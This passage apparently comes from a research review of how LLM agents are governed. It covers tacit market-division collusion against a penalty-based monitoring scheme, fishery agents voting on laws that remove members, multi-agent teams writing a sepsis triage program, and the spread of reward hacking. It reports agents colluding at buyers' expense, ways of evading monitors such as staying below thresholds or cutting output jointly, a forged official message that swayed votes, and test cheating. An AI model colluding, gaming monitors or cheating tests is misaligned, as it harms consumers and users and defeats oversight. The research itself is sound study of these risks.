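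The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 60 × (70 − 40) = 1,800. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, falls by a third. Either firm could gain in the short run by breaking the arrangement. If Firm 1 added 20 units of B, it would earn an extra 200 and Firm 2 would lose 600. But Firm 2 could then start making A, so over many rounds both may prefer to stay out of each other's market.

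*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found that language models can divide a market like this without exchanging messages or being told to collude. The markets ran for 50 rounds, and the models saw only recent results and their own notes. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm gave up one good and never went back to it, and consumer surplus fell to 73 per cent of its equilibrium level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built their experiment on this one.

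### A public graph of penalties

The written ban forbids firms to coordinate output, specialise in some products and leave others to the competitor, or limit production to raise prices. Firms are told that they may be monitored, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores the ban.

For the enforced ban, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed a governance graph, a public list of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them:

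| Standing | Consequence | Where it can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Warning |
| Warning | A public notice | Active when it expires, or Fined |
| Fined | Loss of 35, 75 or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Active or Credited after good conduct, or Suspended |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | Active, or Warning after a new offence |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Active when the time is up |

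A file called the manifest contains the graph, the size of the fines and the procedure for choosing a move. The software publishes it before the first round and cannot change it during the run. Each round then goes like this:

1. Each firm reads the market history and a notice of both firms' standings, then chooses its quantities.
2. A program called the Oracle checks the public market data for four signals: the firms change output in the same direction at once, their outputs stay very similar for several rounds, one firm dominates a good, or a firm concentrates on one good.
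3. If a signal crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case that contains the evidence and identifies the rule at issue.
4. The procedure in the manifest selects a move, such as from Warning to Fined.
5. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph contains this move and that any waiting period is over. It then makes the move and applies the penalty.
6. The Controller records all this in a log that it can extend but not edit. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which rules applied.

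A fined firm that has two clean rounds in a row earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level. It gets no relief while either good remains too concentrated in one firm. The ban is a sanctioned rule, since firms can still choose any quantities, and only a suspension is regimented.

The design draws on electronic institutions, software platforms that researchers began to develop around 2000 to let independently built agents interact. Carles Sierra, one of those researchers, later helped create the Action Situation Language. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. Designers divided the activity into scenes, such as registration or an auction, and specified who could send which messages in each. A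 program called AMELI then ran the institution while the agents interacted. Like the Oracle and the Controller, it required no information about the agents' internal workings.

A platform can regiment messages by refusing any that the scene doesn't permit. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that regimentation leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. Regimentation would also work poorly against collusion, because the same output can be competitive or collusive depending on what the other firm does and for how long.

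### Results under the three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined three models into six pairings and ran each pairing 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They scored every run on two measures, specialisation and concentration. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the goods. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has the whole market.

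Each run gets a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far it exceeds the equilibrium values. For example, a run is in tier 4 if a firm puts more than about 84 per cent of its output into one good, compared with 64 per cent in equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
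| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The mean tiers for each pairing were:

| Pairing | No rule | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
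| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance one time in 32. This is the strongest result the test can give with six pairings, and the pairings are not fully independent because they reuse the same three models.

The written ban had no consistent effect. The tier fell by 0.8 for pairs of Grok agents and rose by 0.67 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, but each figure comes from 15 runs, so even differences this large could be partly chance. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so a host can't rely on mixing models to prevent market division.

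Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat deterrence as a prisoner's dilemma with a fine, in which the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from colluding. Firms that divide the market completely each earn 1,800 a round instead of 1,444, a gain of 356. A 35 per cent fine on 1,800 costs a firm 630, so it cancels the gain if it is imposed in 56 per cent of rounds. A 100 per cent fine needs to be imposed in only 20 per cent. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

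### When the fines target the score

The collusion tier is based on concentration and specialisation, which are also two of the four signals that lead to fines. The notices tell firms that the way to recover is to "diversify across commodities". The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models change a measurable behaviour when notices and fines target it, but weak evidence that buyers benefited, because the paper reports neither prices nor consumer surplus.

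The tier and the harm to buyers can come apart completely in this market:

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer good | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus, equilibrium = 100 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | 70 | 1,800 | 67 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 (lopsided output) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 134 | 4 |
| 38.2 and 21.8 (joint cutback) | 70 | 1,582 | 67 | 0 |

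The lopsided case counts as severe collusion, although buyers do better than they would in equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the earlier experiment often settled at about 80 and 5. Lin and colleagues measured consumer surplus separately from market division, and found that many of the models they tested divided the market but only a few restricted output at buyers' expense.

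In the joint cutback, both firms reduce their output of both goods by 18 per cent. Buyers pay as much as under complete division, but the mix of output doesn't change, so the tier is 0. If the firms made the cut gradually and at different times, all four signals could stay at their equilibrium levels. Some firms may have switched to this form of collusion under enforcement, and only price data could reveal it.

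It is also unclear whether the firms without a rule gained anything by dividing the market. Their average profit of 79,829 equals 27.6 rounds of equilibrium profit, but the paper doesn't state how many rounds a run lasted. One printed notice comes from round 25, so there were at least 25. If a run lasted 25 rounds, the firms earned 11 per cent more than in equilibrium. If it lasted 50, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, they earned 45 per cent less. The paper's measure of excess profit doesn't help, because it compares the profit from a whole run with the equilibrium profit from a single round.

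### What enforcement cost

Profits were 16 per cent lower under enforcement than without a rule, but that figure includes both the fines and changes in the market itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, but they do not report how often false alarms occurred. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, and 43 runs ended in tier 1, the lowest tier that any run reached, so at least 34 of those 43 runs included a warning or a penalty. Either the sanctions worked or they hit firms that were not colluding. To find out, a tester could program two firms to play the equilibrium and count how often the Controller punishes them.

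One printed notice gives reason for concern. It lists a latest fine of $1,442 and total fines of $3,028.20 for a GPT-5 Mini firm. These figures exactly match fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent on a profit of $1,442 a round. The firm would have earned about $2 more in equilibrium, so it lost two rounds' income even though it had made no extra profit in the rounds for which it was fined.

The signal for similar outputs could cause false alarms in other settings, since two competing firms with identical costs would produce identical amounts in equilibrium every round. Suspensions can also hurt buyers, since removing one of two firms leaves a monopoly. With a limit of 100 units, the remaining firm would earn most by charging 72.5 for one good and 77.5 for the other, more than the 70 that two colluding firms would charge. Suspensions were rare, partly because the Controller rejected 244 requests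 when the firm had not yet offended for long enough.

The comparison with the written ban was also slightly uneven. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the fines and credits, kept the one that best reduced severe collusion, and then collected new runs for the comparison. The new runs guard against choosing a version that did well by chance, but the researchers did not select the written ban from several versions in this way.

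They acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds or to cycle through standings that cost nothing, such as a warning that expires. Their market also leaves out contracts, private information, and firms that enter or leave. They recommend tests with three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

### When a written ban is enough

Lee and colleagues cite the experiment as proof that curbing such collusion requires strict enforcement. But the experiment tested only one written ban, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) compared pricing agents whose instructions differed only in a few seemingly harmless phrases, and found that one set of instructions led to substantially higher prices.

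In a later experiment, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two GPT-5-mini agents set prices repeatedly. Without a ban, they charged 57 per cent more than the equilibrium price. When told to avoid collusion, with no penalty attached, they charged 29 per cent less than equilibrium, barely above their costs. The written ban did not improve the same model's behaviour in the Cournot experiment. Each condition had only five runs, and the agents chose prices instead of quantities, so it is hard to say which difference between the experiments explains why the results differed.

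Written and enforced rules can also both succeed, in different ways. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested a rule against passing restricted files to another organisation without permission:

| Rule | Violations in 384 episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Program that checks the file's current label | 22 |
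| Program that checks the original permission | 0 |

The agents never tried to break the detailed written rule. The better of the two enforcement programs blocked attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the task legitimately. The weaker program failed when agents converted or relabelled a file so that its label allowed sharing. Enforcement therefore did worse than a good prompt when it relied on a record the agents could change.

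An agent lost little by obeying this rule, since it could ask for approval and earn 9 points, compared with 10 for breaking it. A firm that gives up a profitable division of the market may lose much more.

### Penalties without notices, and penalties that come late

The governance graph combines fines with notices that tell firms how to avoid them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no runs that had notices without fines, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence on fines alone. Garra had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices and scored the prices from 0 (the equilibrium price) to 1 (the monopoly price). With the prompt that encouraged higher prices, the average score was 0.57 without a rule, 0.24 with a written warning and 0.08 with a penalty that grew as overcharging continued. Garra didn't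 tell the agents about the penalty, so they saw only its effect on their profits. Each condition had seven runs.

Timing may matter as well. In the Cournot experiment, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average, when the firms had had little time to settle into a pattern. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, introduced penalties only after collusion had formed. Pairs of agents checked each other's work, and the rules told them to reject anything that came without a complete record. Rewards favoured acceptance, and many pairs came to approve each other's work anyway. Their rates of mutual approval after the change were:

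| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The 10-point penalty only cancelled the 10-point reward for correctly accepting good work. Agents had nothing to gain by stopping, so a larger penalty might have worked better. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, but the host of a marketplace usually can't do that to its users' agents.

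### Markets with more than two firms

Collusion may be less of a problem in larger markets. When Keppo and colleagues increased the number of DeepSeek-R1 agents in their pricing game, prices exceeded the equilibrium level by 22 per cent with two firms, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Using models of different sizes did not prevent collusion, which fits the finding for mixed pairs in the Cournot experiment. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm did prevent it.

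The governance graph would need new thresholds for such markets. If four equal firms split into two pairs and each pair took one good, concentration would be 0.5, below the 0.65 limit for relief from fines, even though each good would have lost half its sellers. The specialisation signal could still detect the split.

A host also needs to know why firms stay out of each other's markets. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to undercut its rival for one period, and check whether the rival punishes it. Only one of nine prompted language models that set prices punished the undercutting. The others' high prices came mostly from fixed habits that did not depend on the rival.

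In the Cournot market, a tester could make Firm 1 add 20 units of good B and see whether Firm 2 moves into good A. If Firm 2 doesn't react, fear of retaliation isn't keeping the market divided. Firm 1 could then earn the extra 200 every round, and the host might end the division just by prompting firms to try small quantities of the other good.

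## Agents that write, preview and vote on their own laws

In the collusion experiments, researchers wrote the bans and the firms had no say in them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five LLM agents govern a simulated fishery. The agents write laws as short programs, see a trial run of each, vote, and are bound by the laws that pass. The community does its own what-if analysis. It also chooses the rules, a step that the Action Situation Language leaves to someone outside the model.

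### From talking to legislating

The fishery comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

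The agents in GovSim could make promises but not binding rules. Many of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ruined the resource within the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, averaged over the fishery and two similar settings. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor foresight about the long-term effects of a large catch. Agents did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

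Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Candidates write policy agendas, the other agents vote, and the winner's agenda guides the next harvest but is not binding. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare score by 55 per cent and survival time by 129 per cent.

Rehm's version, GovSim-SelfGovern, makes the rules binding. Each round goes like this:

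1. The agents choose their catches.
2. They discuss the results, and each may propose a law, written in the programming language Python.
3. A program runs each law once on a copy of the current state. It rejects laws that create fish from nothing or cap a member's catch below what the member needs to survive. The author can revise a rejected law twice.
4. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of what changed in the trial run. They then vote, and a majority is enough.
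5. Each law that passes runs again every round until the agents repeal it.

A law can cap catches, take back any fish caught over the cap, move fish between members' savings and a common treasury, or remove members from the community.

### Why the third lake cannot feed five

Each agent needs 7 fish a round. If its catch and savings together fall short, it starves and is out of the game for good. The stock changes by this rule:

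S(t+1) = min[ C(t+1), 2 × max(0, S(t) − total catch) ]

S is the stock at the start of a round and C is the lake's capacity. A full lake with a constant capacity therefore supports a catch of half that capacity every round. Rehm tests three lakes over 12 rounds, each of which starts with 100 fish:

| Lake | Capacity | Sustainable catch in the end | Need of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
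| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 |

The third lake's capacity falls from 100 to 85, 70 and then 56. At 56, it can feed exactly four agents, but the earlier rounds yield more fish, so all five might last to round 12 on savings. In round 1, the agents can take 57.5 fish, because the remaining 42.5 double to 85, the most the lake can then hold. By the same reasoning, they can take 50 in round 2, 42 in round 3 and 28 in each later round.

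The lake cannot feed all five agents, even if they plan perfectly. The first three catches add up to 149.5, which is 44.5 more than the agents need. From round 4 on, the catch is 7 short every round, so the savings last until the end of round 9, with 2.5 left over. In round 10 the agents have to take 4.5 more than the lake can replace, which leaves 47 fish for round 11. If they take 35 of those, 24 are left for round 12, which is 11 too few.

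The second lake is less harsh. The same calculation gives early savings of 40 and a total later shortage of 22.5, so five careful agents can all survive.

### When self-government helped

Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that last all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Members whom the community removes by law do not count as starved. The table also shows two other measures. Each row covers 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

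| Lake and arrangement | 12 rounds, nobody starved | 12 rounds, anyone left | Average members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundance, own laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 3.98 |
| Duress, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| Duress, own laws | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.62 |
| Fatal, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal, own laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal, own laws, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.82 |
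| Fatal, one agent decides alone | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.47 |
| Fatal, own laws, stocked treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.40 |

Under abundance, the share of communities that avoided starvation rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75.0 per cent with them. Rehm compared runs in pairs with the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the community with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the one without. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But Rehm ran six such tests, which makes it likelier that at least one would produce a low p-value by chance. Correcting for this raises p to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established. The effect also varied by model. With laws, successes rose from zero to four in five runs for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4.

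The gain vanished under duress and fatal scarcity. The agents proposed laws that would have left fewer members to feed, but voted nearly all of them down. With the third lake, 147 of their 631 proposals could remove members, and 5 of those passed. Most of the bills that named someone for removal in the trial run would have removed two or more members at once. Agents voted for such a bill 6 per cent of the time when it would remove them, and only 18 per cent of the time when it would spare them.

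The longer a community waits to remove a member, the more members it has to remove. If *n* agents have no savings and take 7 fish each, a stock of *S* fish holds steady only if 2 × (*S* − 7*n*) is at least *S*, so *S* must be at least 14*n*. A stock of 56 supports four agents. If all five keep fishing, it falls to 42, which supports three, and then to 14, which supports one. The community could have removed one member at the start, but two rounds later it must remove four. The runs fit this pattern, though there are few of them. All seven communities that first removed someone in the first three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. Communities that acted early may also have been healthier to begin with.

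### Two routes to the same score

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The number of proposals that could remove members barely changed, from 147 to 156, but the number that passed rose from 5 to 47. All 11 successful communities had reduced their membership.

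A treasury stocked with 100 fish had the same effect on the score, though the agents still had to pass a law to hand the fish out. The lake is 7 fish short in each of the last nine rounds, so 63 fish cover the whole gap. Of the 11 successful communities, 10 kept all five members, and the agents rarely proposed removing anyone. All 11 successes came from three of the eight models. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs with the treasury and in none with extended reasoning.

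Rehm also let one agent enact laws without a vote. Every proposal to remove members then took effect, but only 15 per cent of communities avoided starvation. That agent enacted fewer laws per run than the majority did, so the result does not isolate the effect of abolishing the vote.

The benefit of reasoning is surprising given earlier work. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group that could reward and punish its members and one that could not, then decided how much of 20 tokens to give to a common pot. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average and almost always joined the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 and joined that group 28 per cent of the time.

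Selfish reasoning leads to different choices in the two studies. An agent in the token game earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. An agent at a dying lake can work out that it will starve unless some law passes. Rehm's separate voting tests support this explanation. For a law removing one member, extended reasoning raised approval by 14 percentage points under fatal scarcity and lowered it by 2 points under abundance.

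### The same removal, now or later

The trial run applies a law once, to the state of the lake at that moment. Consider a clause like this, simplified from a law that a Mistral Small 4 agent wrote:

```
if world.stock <= 10:
    for agent in world.agents:
        if agent.last_catch + agent.account < 7:
            agent.active = False
```

The last line removes the agent. If the lake holds 40 fish, the condition is false, so the trial run changes nothing and the ballot lists no effects. If the number in the first line is 44, the clause applies immediately and the ballot lists the agent that would be removed.

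In the fishery runs, laws whose removals lay dormant passed more often. With the third lake, in the runs where agents voted, 34 per cent of dormant removal laws passed, compared with 6 per cent of those that named someone. Those laws also differed in other ways, so Rehm set up a controlled test. It took the Mistral agent's law and changed only two things: the stock level that triggers it, and whether the last line removes the selected agent or raises its catch limit. Eight models voted on each version at three levels of scarcity. In half of the ballots, the selected agent was the voter. Of 2,400 votes, 2,382 were usable:

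| What the ballot showed | Law removes the agent | Law helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Deferred effect, nothing listed | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| Deferred effect, with a warning that names the agent | 32.6% | – |

Approval of immediate laws fell by 52 points when they removed someone instead of helping them, but approval of deferred laws fell by only 8. Under fatal scarcity, the voters approved deferred removal laws about as often as the harmless versions.

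The one-sentence summary already mentioned the removal, so the votes are hard to explain by voters not noticing it. Rehm then replaced the summary with the full source code, including the line that removes the agent. Approval fell from 74 to 35 per cent for the deferred removal and from 12 to 4 per cent for the immediate one. Voters who saw the code were also warier of harmless laws. The deferred removal was still about eight times as likely to pass as the immediate one. In 80 per cent of the votes on the deferred removal with the code, the voter mentioned in its stated reason that someone would be removed.

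A follow-up test separated the effect of timing from the effect of the name. Its immediate, unnamed version reported only that one agent would be removed. Approval was:

| Removal | Voter is the one removed | Another agent is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, named | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Immediate, not named | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Deferred, named | 15.3% | 50.6% |
| Deferred, not named | 53.8% | 56.1% |

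Voters were far more willing to remove another agent later than immediately, whether or not they were told which agent it was. Naming the agent mattered mostly when the voter was the one named. Voters could have identified the agent without being told, because the ballot listed every agent's last catch and only one agent had caught less than 7.

Part of the difference between the immediate and deferred laws may be reasonable. A deferred removal might never happen, and a voter can sensibly prefer that to a certain one. Of the 66 dormant removal laws that Rehm's communities enacted, only 24 belonged to runs that later removed a member. But the deferred version is a poor way to save a community. Ten fish, even after they double, can support only one agent without savings, so a law that removes one of five agents only when ten fish are left comes far too late.

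In the fishery runs, agents also passed some laws whose effects the trial run hadn't revealed. Five agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B unanimously passed a law whose preview listed them all as active members, but two rounds later the law removed four of them. Another community passed a welfare law meant to top up poor members' savings from the treasury. Its author forgot to subtract the payments from the treasury, so the program would treat them as fish created from nothing and cancel them every time. The trial run didn't reveal the error because no member was poor at the time.

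### What a better preview would show

A preview could search for the conditions that would activate each dormant clause, much as a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. For the clause above, it would report that removal starts at a stock of 10 and, on current catches, would affect a particular agent. For the welfare law, it would test a state with a poor member and find the bug.

The program could also run the law for several rounds and compare the result with what happens if the agents reject it. With a starting stock of 56, no savings and a catch of 7 each, the forecast without a law is that the stock falls to 42, then 14, and then there are too few fish for everyone. With four members, the forecast is that the stock stays at 56. Unlike the one-round trial, this forecast needs a model of the agents' behaviour, because they may change their catches once the law is in force.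 The program could repeat the agents' recent catches, assume that everyone fishes up to the cap, or run copies of the agents in a copied fishery. If the forecasts differ, the voters should see all of them.

Some laws also need more than one trial under the same conditions. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent described its law as a "fair lottery", but the code sorted members by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there equally long, so the order of the list decided, and the first agent on it stayed while the other four had to go. A preview that shuffled the list would have exposed this. A single trial of a real lottery would show only one draw, and the agent removed in the trial might stay when the law takes effect. The preview should therefore show each member's chance of removal. If everyone would starve unless one of the five left, even a selfish voter should agree before the draw,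 because a one-in-five risk of removal is better than near-certain starvation.

Better information might not save more communities. The warning that named the agent cut approval of the deferred removal from 55 to 33 per cent, largely because agents voted against their own removal. In another test, Rehm added a general explanation of the lake's limits to the ballot, and approval rose by only about 7 points. Rehm did not test a forecast that compared passing the law with rejecting it, which might have a greater effect.

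The source of the preview also matters. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, an automated search found a fake official correction that raised the votes for removing a member from 3 to 37 out of 40. The message falsely claimed that the lake, which was full, could not feed everyone and that the member had agreed to leave. A host that lets agents vote on laws should therefore generate the preview itself and prevent agents from imitating it.

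### Who writes the law and who lives under it

Other experiments with lawmaking agents separate the steps that Rehm combines. In *Project Sid* (2024), 25 agents paid taxes into community chests and amended the tax rules halfway through a 20-minute simulation. In some runs, the rules stayed fixed for comparison. The simulation had no police because law-enforcing agents would have been too complex to build.

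In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had agents draft rules for dilemmas in AI governance, argue for them and vote on them. An agent earned 10 points if its own proposal won, so the votes partly measured self-promotion. Llama 2 agents voted for their own proposals 87 per cent of the time in groups of five copies of the model, but in groups of ten different models, no model did so more than 44 per cent of the time. Nobody carried out the rules, so the votes cannot show whether agents would choose good ones.

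Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, had a separate language model make the laws. A simulated company tries to get more out of three workers, the workers can sue or strike, and the legislature revises the law in response to their lawsuits. Each time the legislature closed a loophole, the company looked for another, which a trial run on the current state could not have predicted. The workers' average welfare was 67.5 with evolving laws and 58.8 without any, but this difference could be chance because each condition had six runs and the results varied widely. In another condition, 70 per cent of the rulings and laws that favoured the workers were overturned to favour the company. The workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, and the company about five times as many.

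The lawmakers in Rehm's fishery bear the consequences of their own laws, so they have a reason to care about the result. But this also means that every member who might have to leave can vote on whether that happens.

### Who should choose the criterion

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result, and this choice changes the ranking in Rehm's figures. Extended reasoning and the stocked treasury tie at 27.5 per cent if the criterion is that nobody starves. The treasury is clearly better on the number of members left, with 1.40 against 0.82, but extended reasoning is ahead on whether anyone is left, with 37.5 against 32.5 per cent. The main measure also counts a community as a success if it expels four members and the fifth survives. Indeed, the Sonnet agent's supposed lottery passed by three votes to two, and the run that adopted it was the only success among the 40 runs with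 ordinary voting on the third lake.

An outside researcher's criterion can also miss what matters. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) scored a simulated legislature partly by scanning speeches, bills and media reports for signs of power-seeking, such as a proposal to ban the minority from a debate. A charter that told lawmakers to put public welfare first cut the power-seeking score from 1.85 to 0.92, and an AI mediator cut it further, to 0.45. But the charter was part of the lawmakers' prompts, so it may only have taught them to sound less power-hungry. Citizens' welfare also improved, which is some evidence of a real effect.

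The case for letting the governed choose is strongest when they are people. Members of a fishing village know what they need and can weigh a smaller catch against a neighbour's departure. AI agents on a platform act for users, and their votes can be a poor guide to what those users want. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake too small for five agents, and they approved it 34 per cent of the time. Approval rose to 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community that also promised sacrifice would be rewarded, and fell to 2.5 per cent with a note to put their own survival first. A criterion chosen by such a vote could depend on a sentence in each agent's prompt.

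The users and the host should therefore choose the criterion and the limits on what a law may do, and the agents should propose and vote on laws within those limits. Two recent designs divide the work in roughly this way. *AgentCity* (2026) has agents write laws as self-executing contracts under a fixed layer written by humans, who also judge the consequences. Rehm notes that the paper reports no completed evaluation. *Governance by Design* (2026) separates the agents' political rules, which can be amended through set procedures, from lasting human values that determine which rules are permissible. Niranjani and colleagues suggest another combination, in which an automated search finds the first rules and the agents amend them as conditions change.

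The limits also reflect a choice of values. Rehm's program rejects any law that caps a member's catch below the survival level, but it allows the community to expel that member, even without a warning or evidence of wrongdoing. Yet the agents seemed to care about procedure. Approval of removing another member fell by 28 points when a note required a documented violation and a prior warning, which the proposed law lacked, but by only 10 points when a note instead stated that the removed member would not survive.

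The host should settle these questions while the lake is still full, before anyone knows whose agent might have to leave. Rehm's voters supported a deferred removal almost equally whether they or someone else would be removed, as long as the ballot did not name the agent. When it did, support for their own removal was 35 points lower.

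## Rules for teams of AI agents, and whether test results hold in use

The agents in Rehm's fishery compete for fish. Many companies instead assign several agents to one job and need rules for who does what, who may change whose work, and who answers for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen changes to such rules.

### Nobody in charge of safety

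In the main task, agents write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, so the agents have to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients, 28 have sepsis, and the program must treat at least 27 of them to meet the 95 per cent target. Treating only those 27 costs $1,445 per patient on average, while a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments.

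Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not message each other. Each arrangement had about 30 runs per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 points for two less capable models.

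The gap changed little when reviewers had to approve each part, when every coder was responsible for safety, or when coders had to refer their concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

It worked better to appoint a safety lead, a coder responsible for making the whole program safe and authorized to edit anyone's files. In Ostrom's terms, a position rule creates the role and a choice rule gives it powers. It also helped if the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Each measure alone had uneven results, and only the two together reliably brought teams up to the single agent's level.

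To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after allowing for these three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, in percentage points | Extra cases after allowing for the three behaviours |
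|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The single agent and the safety lead both lose most of their advantage. This fits what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility, in which each coder looks after its own part and nobody checks the whole. The document seems instead to make agents more cautious. The evidence is indirect, though, because the model that read the transcripts already knew how many patients each program had missed.

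A program can also get a higher safety score just by being more cautious. One that treated all 100 patients would catch every case, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. Teams with both a lead and a document caught more cases than the single agent, but they did not necessarily do better work.

The same two measures together did best in another task, a news recommender, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. The recommender's safety goal was also unreachable. It allowed at most 5 per cent misinformation in a list of 50 articles. Half of the 90 candidates were misinformation, so any list had to include at least five misinformation articles, or 10 per cent.

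### How one accepted cheat becomes many

Agents also learn from their teammates which rules they can break. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In teams, a shared record showed each teammate's code from the previous round, and software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

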